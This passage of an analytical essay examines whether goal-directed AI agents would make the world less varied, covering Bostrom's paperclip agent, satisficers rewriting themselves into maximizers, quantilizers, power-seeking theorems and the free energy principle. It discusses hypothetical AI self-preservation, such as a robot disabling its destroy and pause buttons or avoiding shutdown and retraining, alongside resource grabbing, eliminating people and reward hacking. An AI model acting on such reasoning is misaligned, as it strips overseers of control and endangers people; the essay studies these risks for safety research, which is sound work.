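
An AI asked to make only a fixed number of paperclips might still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips and then stop. A reasonable agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since it may have miscounted or have false memories. Recounting the paperclips therefore has a higher expected utility than halting, and the AI might keep building infrastructure to recount them better. In his 2012 paper, an agent that has made 32 paperclips keeps running tests and acquiring the resources to run more.

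For example, suppose full success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent starts with a 1% chance of having failed. Each further step halves that chance.

| Step | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain from the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 |
| 4 | 0.063% | 0.00063 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.00031 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 0.00016 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.00008 |

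If steps carry no penalty, the agent never stops, because each step still brings some gain, however small. If each step carries a penalty of 0.0001 of the value of full success, the agent stops after six steps, because the seventh would gain less than the penalty. It then has about one chance in 6,400 of having failed. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the agent takes only three more steps.

So the agent keeps going forever only if the cost of each step keeps falling, however low it starts. Suppose the first step costs 0.004 and each later one costs half as much as the one before. Each step then costs less than the agent gains from it, so the agent never stops. Bostrom expects something like this from a very advanced AI, whose cost of acquiring resources would keep falling. He thinks it might go on improving its safeguards indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

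A goal defined only in terms of paperclips doesn't treat using up steel, electricity or other people's farmland as a loss. People stop rechecking their results because they have other things to do, but an agent with one goal may have nothing else to do, so it might keep testing whether it has met that goal. Bostrom notes that the agent would stop testing if another action had a higher expected utility. He also allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation, or if its goal penalizes very wide-ranging effects on the world.

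A further step can also endanger the paperclips. The seventh step reduces the chance of failure by about one in 12,800. If it also has a one in 10,000 chance of provoking people to seize the paperclips and melt them down, the agent does better to skip it. Seizing a continent to build counting machines would presumably be riskier still. This risk is a good reason for caution while people can still resist, but it shrinks as the agent becomes more secure.

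A deadline also limits the agent, because checking its work is useful only while it can still correct a mistake. Bostrom notes that, in the standard model, information has no value if it will never affect a decision. An agent that wants a million paperclips to exist at midnight, and cares about nothing afterwards, therefore gains nothing from recounting them at one in the morning, though it may take a great many precautions before midnight. Telling an agent to fetch your milk "as soon as possible" doesn't set such a deadline, so it could still have reason to keep checking that it had fetched the milk.

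Limiting an AI's goal to one place may not limit its effects to that place. Bostrom imagines an AI that cares only about a small region, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to work out how best to use that region and to build stronger defences against threats from outside it.

### Checking, spares and simpler surroundings

An agent that keeps reducing its doubt can check its work, make spares or simplify its surroundings. Only simplifying its surroundings is homogenization. A recount improves the agent's knowledge and changes nothing in the world except the computer that does the counting.

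A few spares can greatly reduce an agent's risk of falling short of its goal. Suppose an agent needs at least ten sound paperclips, and each one it makes has an independent 1% chance of being faulty. If it makes exactly ten, the chance that at least one is faulty is 9.6%. With one spare, the chance of having fewer than ten sound ones falls to 0.5%, and with two it falls to 0.02%. Removing every source of faults from the factory would be much harder than making two more paperclips. An agent that must have *exactly* ten can't keep spares that would take it over ten, so it has to rely more on checking and repair.

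Spares don't protect against an event that destroys them all. If a warehouse has a 1% chance of burning down, keeping a hundred spares inside it doesn't reduce that risk. Keeping some in a second warehouse with an independent 1% risk reduces the chance of losing everything to one in 10,000. This works only if the two warehouses don't share a weakness, so an agent trying to minimize its risk of failure has a reason to vary its safeguards. It might use warehouses in different climates, with different alarms.

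Checking and spares work badly against the disturbances that remain, above all people who oppose the agent and can adapt to what it does. Homogenization then becomes more attractive. The agent might want fewer people near the warehouses, or the same routine for everyone who stayed. It might also prefer the backup systems and perimeter defences that Bostrom mentions. In Ashby's terms a wall is buffering, like the tortoise's shell, and the disturbances continue on the other side of it. An agent that loses nothing by taking more steps would have reason to use all of these measures, but one that stops after six steps might never get beyond checks and spares.

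A ceiling can even strengthen the incentive to remove disturbances. Suppose an agent has a million paperclips, and enough steel and energy either to make another million or to take the seventh step in the table. A linear maximizer would make the extra million, because the seventh step is worth only about 80 paperclips to it. An agent with a ceiling at one million has no use for more paperclips, so it would put any spare capacity into security. The maximizer cares more about security as its stock grows. With a trillion paperclips at risk, removing one chance in 10,000 of losing them all is worth 100 million paperclips. So which agent would simplify its surroundings more depends on what else it could do with the same resources.

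### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

People rarely behave like either agent. The economist Herbert Simon argued that they satisfice, meaning they stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. An AI that stopped in the same way might make its paperclips without recounting them forever.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer may not remain one. His satisficer values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 9. Once it has a 90% chance of ten paperclips, it neither makes more nor keeps counting the ones it has. But if it can rewrite its own code, it can also meet its target by becoming a maximizer. The expected total would be at least as high, because a maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one.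 If the satisficer's ordinary plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximizer is the easier option. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless they have an exceedingly well-programmed ban on rewriting themselves this way.

Commenters asked why an agent that already expected to reach its target would bother to become a maximizer. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. A commenter called BruceyB then gave an example of an agent that has to become a maximizer to reach its target. Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which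 is below her target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, because she would then refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected total to 9.

The example depends on Sally judging one decision at a time. Another commenter pointed out that if she could choose a whole strategy at the start, she could plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximizer. That seems too strong when several strategies reach the target, because the agent then needs some other way to choose between them and need not choose the one with the most paperclips.

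Much of the disagreement came from the definition of a satisficer, which also matters for variety. Armstrong's agent applies its target to the average, so it rates a sure 9 paperclips and an even chance of 18 or none equally. One commenter proposed applying the limit to each outcome instead. Paperclips beyond the ninth would then count for nothing, and the agent would value the gamble at only 4.5. Like the agents with a ceiling in the decision-theory table, it would give something up for steadier results, which Armstrong's agent would not do. Armstrong and one of his critics eventually agreed that satisficers of the first kind tend to become maximizers, and that those of the second kind already are maximizers, with a bounded utility function.

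A stopping rule also doesn't determine which good-enough option the agent finds first. Suppose a farming AI needs a plan with an expected harvest of at least 90 tonnes. Crop rotation would yield 92, and levelling the whole district for one crop would yield 140. A maximizer levels the district. A satisficer that starts with small changes to the existing farm stops at crop rotation, but one that happens to consider levelling first chooses that. We can predict little about a satisficer's effect on the landscape unless we also know the order in which it considers its options.

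Commenters suggested that a satisficer might also cause trouble without changing itself, by building a maximizing helper that could carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had what it wanted. But one pointed out that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition, so a satisficer might do better to make modest requests that people would grant.

Another objection was that an agent may need enough of several things. Maximizing wheat, for example, could leave it without enough timber and clean water. Armstrong answered that the agent could combine its needs into one score, the smallest margin by which it meets any of them, and satisfice on that score. The critic replied that every extra need makes it harder to find a plan that neglects whatever the goal leaves out. This suggests that a long list of modest requirements might protect variety better than a single one, at least for things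 connected with something on the list.

In *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021), the AI researcher Alex Turner reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion without relying on self-modification. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice of nine. Some of the ten outcomes are good enough for an agent's goal, and the agent picks one of those at random. If every outcome is equally likely to suit its goal, the agent goes through the second door nine times out of ten. Turner's theorems generalize this counting argument into a claim about agents keeping their options open.

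The counting argument assumes that the agent has no bias towards nearby or undramatic outcomes, but a well-ordered search might supply that bias. An agent can also gain options without making the world less varied. A traveller who buys a rail pass has more options, for example, but the towns on the line are as different as before. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, goes further and challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in leading arguments that AI systems will seek power.

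### Designs that stop short of maximizing

Some researchers have tried to specify how a non-maximizing agent should choose. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities.

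Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means that the probability of each remaining action rises by a factor of 1/q. The others drop to zero. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the original distribution

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans for a valley. One of them levels it, doing 5,000 units of harm, and the rest do no harm. Picking a plan at random gives an expected harm of 5. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so its expected harm is 50 if the levelling plan is among them and zero if it isn't. A maximizer that ranked the levelling plan first would always choose it, doing 5,000 units of harm.

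A quantilizer is therefore unlikely to homogenize the world in a way nobody would think of. It protects much less against ordinary homogenization. If a third of farmers would level the land and sow one crop, and those plans have the highest expected yields, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will always choose one of them. The bound still holds, but only because the original distribution was already quite harmful.

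Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition matters because the increases in probability can multiply. Over three separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the original distribution. So a quantilizer could still simplify the world gradually, through steps that each look normal. Quantilizers do have some protection against Armstrong's problem. If the original distribution makes handing over to a maximizer very unlikely, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it, even if doing so would serve the goal very well.

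The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and co-authors have proposed aspiration-based agents, which aim for a set average, or a range around it, and treat too much as a miss as well as too little. At each step, such an agent works out the highest and lowest averages it can still reach, then chooses an action and later targets that together keep the overall average on target. Suppose the target is 100 paperclips, and one machine would make 80 while another would make 130. Using the first machine with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 gives an average of 100. Turning into a paperclip maximizer would overshoot the target, so Armstrong's shortcut no longer works.

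This target resembles the set value of a stability-seeking goal, but it applies to the average rather than to each result. The random choice of machine fully meets the agent's goal, although it never produces 100 paperclips. A stability-seeker with squared loss would prefer a guaranteed 76 paperclips. The basic design therefore gives the agent no reason to make the world less varied. A developer would restore that reason by telling the agent to prefer the least variable plan that meets the target.

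Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that has no outside task at all. Its objective is to increase people's power, meaning roughly the number of different goals they could achieve if they chose to. The AI does not try to guess which of these goals anyone actually has. For each possible goal it estimates the probability V that a person pursuing it would succeed. It raises each probability to a power ζ (zeta), adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

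power = log₂ (sum of V^ζ over all possible goals)

With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, a few simple situations come out as follows.

| What the person can do | Sum | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; one of four outcomes happens at random | 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 | −2 |
| Nothing; the same outcome always happens | 1 | 0 |
| Choose between two coin tosses with four different results | 4 × (1/2)² = 1 | 0 |
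| Choose between two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Choose among four certain outcomes | 4 | 2 |

The AI scores highest when people can choose reliably among many outcomes, so it has reason to keep a wide range of futures within their reach. But it also has reason to remove variety that nobody controls. Suppose a river floods one of four fields at random each spring. The AI would most prefer gates that let the farmer choose which field to flood. If that is impossible, it would prefer that the river flood the same field every year rather than a random one, even though the farmer gains no choice. It has this second preference because the researchers set ζ above 1 to reward reducing uncertainty. With ζ = 1, the first two situations would score the same, as would the two coin tosses and the two certain outcomes.

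The same preference can shorten the list of options that people get. Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If the AI can offer any number of actions, each serving a different goal, the best number is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the right action. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. Raising ζ to 3 cuts the number to about 10. An AI designed to protect human choice might therefore thin out a confusing world, and more so the more its designers valued reliability.

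Other parts of the design restrain it. The objective gives extra weight to people with little power, so that no gain for someone who already has at least a binary choice can make up for taking away another person's last binary choice. The AI also maximizes "softly", choosing better actions more often without always choosing the best. In the experiment, it would be 32 times as likely to choose an action with half the expected loss of another, but only 1.6 times as likely to choose one with about 9% less. The researchers hope this softness will limit the damage if their measure leaves out something important about power. It makes an extreme simplification less certain, but still likely if the AI scores that simplification far above the alternatives.

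The experiment took place in a small grid world with one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This is encouraging as a proof of concept, but the environment contained no uncontrolled variety for the robot to preserve or remove. The researchers' analysis of other situations is less reassuring. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button would usually disable the destroy button, because it could not help anyone once destroyed. If it considered itself very empowering, it might disable the pause button too.

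## Theorems about agents whose goals are drawn at random

Instrumental convergence is a claim about nearly all goals, but a thought experiment about a paperclip maximizer covers only goals like that one. Another way to test the claim is to pick goals at random and work out how many of the resulting agents would take a given action. Philosophers and computer scientists have proved several theorems about such agents. One gives some support to Sotala's proposal that a more predictable world is useful for almost any goal, though less than it first appears to.

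### Why random desires favour predictable acts

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow begins with a finite list of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might turn out, including what the agent does. He represents the agent's desires by giving each world a number, which is higher the more the agent wants that world. For his main result, he draws every number independently from the same normal distribution (a bell curve) to represent ignorance about the agent's goal. No world is more likely than another to suit the agent, and learning how much it wants one world tells us nothing about how much it wants the others.

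The agent then chooses between acts. Each act A gives every world W a probability P(W), and the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = sum of P(W) × D(W) over all worlds

where D(W) is how much the agent wants world W. Since we don't know the desires, the expected utility of an act is a random quantity from our point of view. Its average is the same for every act, because it is always a weighted average of numbers that have the same average themselves.

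Its spread differs between acts. Multiplying a random number by p multiplies its variance by p², and the variances of independent numbers add up. If each desire has standard deviation σ, then

variance of EU(A) = σ² × sum of P(W)²

The standard deviation is therefore σ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The standard deviations for some simple acts, with σ = 1, are as follows.

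| Possible results of the act | Summed squared probabilities | Spread of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One certain result | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally likely results | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 0.71 |
| Four equally likely results | 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 | 0.5 |
| A hundred equally likely results | 100 × 1/10,000 = 1/100 | 0.1 |

The spread shrinks because good and bad results partly cancel. An act with four possible results is excellent for the agent only if most of those results have high values, while one high value is enough for an act with a guaranteed result.

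Gallow proves that, with the other acts held fixed, an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. Its expected utility varies more across randomly drawn goals, so it is well above average more often. The best of several acts is usually one whose expected utility is well above average.

This bias appears only across all possible agents, because a predictable act is more often the one an agent wants most. It doesn't come from risk aversion or the curvature of utility. The numbers are already utilities, so each agent values a gamble at its average utility and gives up nothing for certainty itself.

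### The size of the bias

Gallow illustrates the result with three acts, which the agent chooses with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Acts with one, two and four equally likely results produce these figures. An unbiased agent would choose each act with a probability of one third, so the act with a certain result is about five percentage points more likely to be chosen than it would be without the bias.

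The percentages depend only on the ratios between the spreads, so they would be the same if the three acts left one million, two million and four million equally likely histories. In Ashby's measure, each doubling of the number of histories adds one bit of variety.

The bias disappears when the agent has only two acts to choose from. Gallow proves that a random agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as B to A, however much more predictable A is. The two expected utilities have the same average and are symmetric around it, so their difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A random agent whose only options were to level a valley or leave it alone would therefore be as likely to do one as the other.

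The theorems also guarantee unpredictable acts a minimum chance of being the best. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance. Even if one act has so many possible results that its expected utility is almost always average, it is still the best whenever both of the others are below average, which happens a quarter of the time. With four acts the minimum is 12.5%, and with *n* acts it is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

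The bias can be larger than in Gallow's illustration. Suppose one act has a certain result, and each of nine others has a hundred equally likely results. The certain act is the best about 44% of the time, compared with 10% for an unbiased choice. It can never be the best more than half the time, since it beats any single rival only half the time. Contrasts this sharp may be rare, since no real act settles the whole of history, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

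These theorems also depend heavily on whether the agent can care how a result comes about. If it cares only about final results and can bring about any of them for certain, a gamble between them can never be better than the best certain one, whatever its goal. Gallow includes the agent's own choice in the description of each world, so an agent may, for example, enjoy not knowing what will happen. He proves that every available act is then uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires. He thinks this version is more realistic, because an agent that mainly wants to calculate digits of pi might resent time spent on anything else. But a pure paperclip maximizer cares only about the final result, so the case for certainty is stronger for such an agent than his theorem suggests.

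### Would such an agent remove other agents?

Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, online for comment. A reader asked whether a bias against chance would imply a bias towards eliminating other agents, since the world would presumably be more predictable without them.

Gallow replied that a bias toward an option only makes it more likely than it would be if all options were equally likely, and when there are many options, that starting probability is tiny. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

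His more interesting reply was that predictability should be judged over the whole history that follows a choice, including any attempt to remove people. A world without people might be quiet, but people would respond to the attempt, perhaps in ways that are very hard to foresee. If leaving people alone leads to a hundred equally likely histories, that choice has a spread of 0.1. If a struggle could go in a thousand equally likely ways, each followed by a different but perfectly orderly future, removing people would have a spread of only 0.03 and be less predictable. If the struggle could go in just 25 ways, the spread would be 0.2, and removing people would be more predictable. Which choice is more predictable therefore depends on whether the uncertainty added by the struggle exceeds the reduction in uncertainty after people are gone.

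This reply works less well for other kinds of homogenization. Levelling a hill meets no resistance unless people object, so an agent might foresee the whole project quite accurately. But the bias can count against ambitious projects in general. Gallow points out that an agent may not know what it will choose after improving its own thinking, so self-improvement could leave more to chance. If the agent is very novel and disruptive, even staying in existence could leave more to chance than ending its existence.

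Gallow found a second bias, towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. Nine of its ten possible plans begin by waiting, so an agent with random goals has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. An agent that decides afresh each day also usually waits, because it takes today's prize only if it prefers it to every later one.

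This second bias might protect other agents. Gallow suggests that a future without people could contain fewer choices, since other decision-makers keep giving an agent new decisions to make. He says he has no sense of which bias would be larger in practice. A bias towards possible choices can also lead an agent to take risks. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a random agent will probably play, because playing makes further choices possible.

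The third bias Gallow found is towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can either choose between two prizes later or change its desires now so that it will choose the first. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one, so it keeps them two times out of three. People who might retrain an AI could therefore look like a threat to it. But Gallow adds that the same people might help it satisfy its desires in other ways, so this bias doesn't settle the matter either.

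### Options and variety

An earlier theorem, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), makes the link between options and power more precise. It applies to agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward that depends on which state they are in. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that earns the most reward over time, though later rewards may count for less.

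The theorems define "most goals" by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose going left leads to a dead end, while going right leads to a junction where the agent can settle in either of two states. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The highest reward is on the left in two of the six possible orders and on the right in the other four, so going right is optimal for most orders.

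The general proof supposes that the futures on the right include a copy of those on the left, identical except for the labels of some states. For every set of rewards that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies makes right better. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, right is therefore better in at least as many of the shuffled versions as left. Since an agent that is shut down stays in one state forever, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing their long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown.

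"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of goals and excluding the reward for the state it is already in. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it must choose between two such permanent states has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of the two rewards.

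Power in this sense depends on which outcomes the agent can choose, not on how many can happen. For example, suppose a block can be in any of nine places. If the agent has a crane that can put the block anywhere and leave it there, its power is 0.9, the average of the highest of nine random numbers. If the agent can't affect where the block is, its power is 0.5, whether the wind moves the block about at random or the block is stuck in one place. Stopping the wind therefore gives no extra power to an agent that can't move the block. But if the agent has a crane that works only in still air, stopping the wind raises its power from 0.5 to 0.9.

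Keeping options open can be a reason to preserve variety. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because it can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one. This protects the vase only until the robot has a use for breaking it. If the robot's goal is random, a final state with a broken vase is as likely to be its favourite as the same state with the vase intact.

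An agent with randomly drawn goals is also unlikely to want a uniform world for its own sake, because few of the possible arrangements of the world are uniform. Suppose an agent can plant each of ten fields with any of four crops and then leave them that way forever. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 arrangements, and only four of them have the same crop in every field. If the agent's rewards for arrangements are random, the chance that its favourite is uniform is one in 262,144. The chance that its favourite is the existing arrangement is about one in a million, so the agent would almost certainly change the existing arrangement but would very rarely plant the same crop in every field.

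Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments, but even superhuman systems rarely learn optimal policies in complicated environments.

### When power predicts behaviour

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about random goals than Gallow does. He requires only that shuffling utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable the assignment of utilities is, that no goal is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. The utilities don't have to follow a bell curve, and the agent's desires don't have to be independent of each other.

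Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each outcome some probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that position, and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

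Tarsney's first two results support gaining control over variety more clearly than they support removing it. If a herd wanders at random between two pastures, an agent that builds a gate can choose which pasture the herd uses. It can also reproduce the random wandering by tossing a coin, so it gains lotteries without losing any. Killing the herd would make the pastures more predictable, but the agent could no longer bring about any outcome with a herd in it. The results therefore favour building the gate, but they do not rank killing the herd against leaving it alone.

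Most real choices involve trade-offs like this. Tarsney proves that, given only his three assumptions, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of power over four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two agents.

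| | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please resembles a satisficer with a low threshold. It wants protection from the one bad outcome, and it has a stronger reason to remove disturbances that could only make things worse than an agent that is hard to please, which wants more influence over the one good outcome. We can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which sort of goal is more common.

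Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent would find that attractive, unless it could already expect a very good result or would have to sacrifice a lot to try. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out things like a quiet private life, the theorems may predict very little.

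An agent with near-absolute power would face little uncertainty in trying to remove other agents, because it could overwhelm any resistance. This weakens Gallow's reply. But the agent would also gain less from removing people who could no longer frustrate it. Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each could get any topping just by suggesting it, so they all have absolute power over the order.

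### From a useful means to a catastrophe

Even if a less varied world were useful for most goals, it wouldn't follow that most agents would try to bring it about. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something helps with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

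Thorstad's objection applies equally to homogenization. A farmer may find a level field convenient without wanting to level the county, let alone drive out the neighbours. But the objection assumes that the agent cares about something homogenization would damage. Bostrom's imaginary agents don't, so the objection doesn't settle what they would do. It does show that anyone predicting a catastrophe needs a reason to expect agents of that kind.

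Thorstad also challenges Turner and colleagues' reliance on counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, which would make the danger easy to avoid. The obvious reply is that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, but then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

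The same problem affects Gallow's result, which depends on every world receiving its own independent number. Many things left to chance, such as which leaves fall first in autumn, matter little to an agent, so it has little reason to make them less varied. Suppose that nine tenths of the variance in how much an agent wants a result comes from the act and one tenth comes from chance. The three acts with one, two and four possible results then have chances of about 34%, 33% and 33%, and the bias towards predictability almost vanishes.

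A goal that treats similar results alike can also make uniformity more likely. An agent that wants as much wheat as possible judges all million arrangements of crops by the same measure, and on good soil a uniform arrangement scores highest. The one-in-262,144 chance applies only to goals with no such pattern.

### Random goals and trained goals

Developers don't choose an AI's desires by drawing them at random from a bell curve. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument and calls it a fair concern that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. When a reader of his draft doubted that the models matched reality, he defended the decision theory as standard and asked what distribution of desires would be better. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they may fail. Tarsney offers no argument that real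 AI systems will have random goals.

Even modest training could outweigh the bias towards predictability. In the example with three acts, the act with four possible results has a 29% chance of being the best. If training raises the agent's desire for all four results by one standard deviation, that chance rises to 73%. Training could equally favour the predictable act, for instance if developers reward the system for keeping output steady.

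Thorstad makes a similar point about shuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a thief, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. His upbringing and his capacity to learn made the swapped values very unlikely, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't change that. He argues that good training data and a capacity for moral learning could also make harmful values very unlikely in an AI.

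When training goes wrong, the mistakes are not random either. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as it could where they were plentiful, then caused deforestation in new environments. It made its surroundings less varied as a by-product of a goal very close to the intended one. Another agent, rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, learned to put a bucket over its head, which reduced what it could see but left the garden unchanged.

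Thorstad expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes of this kind. To illustrate, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognise what people would object to, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act on a real task.

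In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects the idea that an intelligent agent has one rigid goal. He follows Ashby in treating a goal as keeping many connected variables within limits. He argues that these variables interact in so many ways that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome, so a complete utility function for the real world is impossible. He concludes that this rules out the scenario in which AI systems converge on the same dangerous means. He also argues that language models have no drive to preserve themselves, take their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from the text they learn from.

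But people can build a system that pursues an incomplete utility function without having a complete one. Heylighen's own examples include King Midas and AI systems that exploit loopholes in their rewards, and in both cases the harm comes from what the goal leaves out. The same means can also be useful to an agent that has no drive of its own, if a user gives it a goal.

Goals of the kind Ashby described might even give an agent more reason to homogenize. Suppose it has to keep 100 independent variables within limits, and each has a 1% chance of going out of range in a given year. The chance that all of them stay in range that year is only 37%. To raise it to 90%, the agent has to cut each risk to about 0.1%, and one way to do that is to make its surroundings calmer. But if the variables include the number of species in a valley, or how freely the people living there can change their plans,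 simplifying the valley would push those variables out of range.

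## The claim that every goal-directed system minimizes surprise

Under Gallow's theorem, predictable acts have only a modest advantage, and only among agents with random goals. A stronger claim is that having a goal, or merely staying alive, consists in minimizing surprise. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an observation. In base 2, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits.

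There is a good case that every agent minimizes surprise, at least as a way of describing agents. This would give nearly every capable agent a reason to homogenize its surroundings if a uniform world were always less surprising than a varied one, but a uniform world is not always less surprising.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that living things survive only within a small range of states. A fish has to stay in water, and a human body has to stay near 37 degrees. His free energy principle describes organisms as resisting disorder by acting to keep surprise low. *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, a paper that applies the principle to sleep, explains that entropy is the average of surprise over time, so an organism that keeps surprise low also keeps its states from spreading out.

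An organism usually can't calculate surprise exactly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposes that it reduces free energy instead, a quantity that is never lower than the surprise:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the organism has moved from its earlier beliefs. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the observation under its new beliefs. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (Lundh, 2026), a review of a book by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, repeats the book's example of an apparent apple that turns out to be a frog. Suppose you are 90% sure that it is an apple and 10% sure that it is a frog, and then it moves. In your model, apples move 1% of the time and frogs 50%, so the movement has a probability of 5.9% and a surprise of 4.1 bits. Your free energy is 6.8 bits if you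 become certain that it is an apple and 4.3 bits if you become certain that it is a frog. The best belief, about 85% frog, lowers it to 4.1 bits, and no further change of belief can reduce it.

Action can lower surprise by changing what happens next, as in Lundh's example of opening a window when a room is too warm. This works only if the model includes preferences. A model that only described the world would give a hot room a high probability on a hot day, and you would have no reason to open the window. In active inference, the theory of behaviour that Friston and others have built on the principle, the model therefore gives a higher probability to the states an organism needs. Lundh finds it hard to see how a bacterium could have such beliefs.

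If the model of body temperature is a bell curve centred on 37 degrees, the surprise of a temperature is a constant plus a multiple of its squared distance from 37. Minimizing surprise then means minimizing squared loss, which is the goal of a stability-seeker, an agent that would give up a lot for a steadier world. Representing other goals this way requires different models.

### Turning utility into description length

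John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) showed how to find such a model for any agent that maximizes expected utility. The argument uses efficient codes, which give common items short descriptions. In Morse code, for example, the common letter E is a single dot, while Q takes four dots and dashes. In an ideal code for a probability distribution P, a state X takes −log P(X) bits to describe, which equals its surprise.

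Multiplying a utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes what the agent chooses. So we can pick a positive number α and a constant β such that

α × u(X) + β = log P(X)

Rearranging gives P(X) = e^β × e^(αu(X)), using natural logarithms. This expression is always positive, and β can be set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The states the agent likes best then have the highest probabilities and the shortest descriptions. Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected description length.

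Suppose a field can end up as an orchard, a meadow or a car park, with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and we choose α so that each unit of utility saves one bit.

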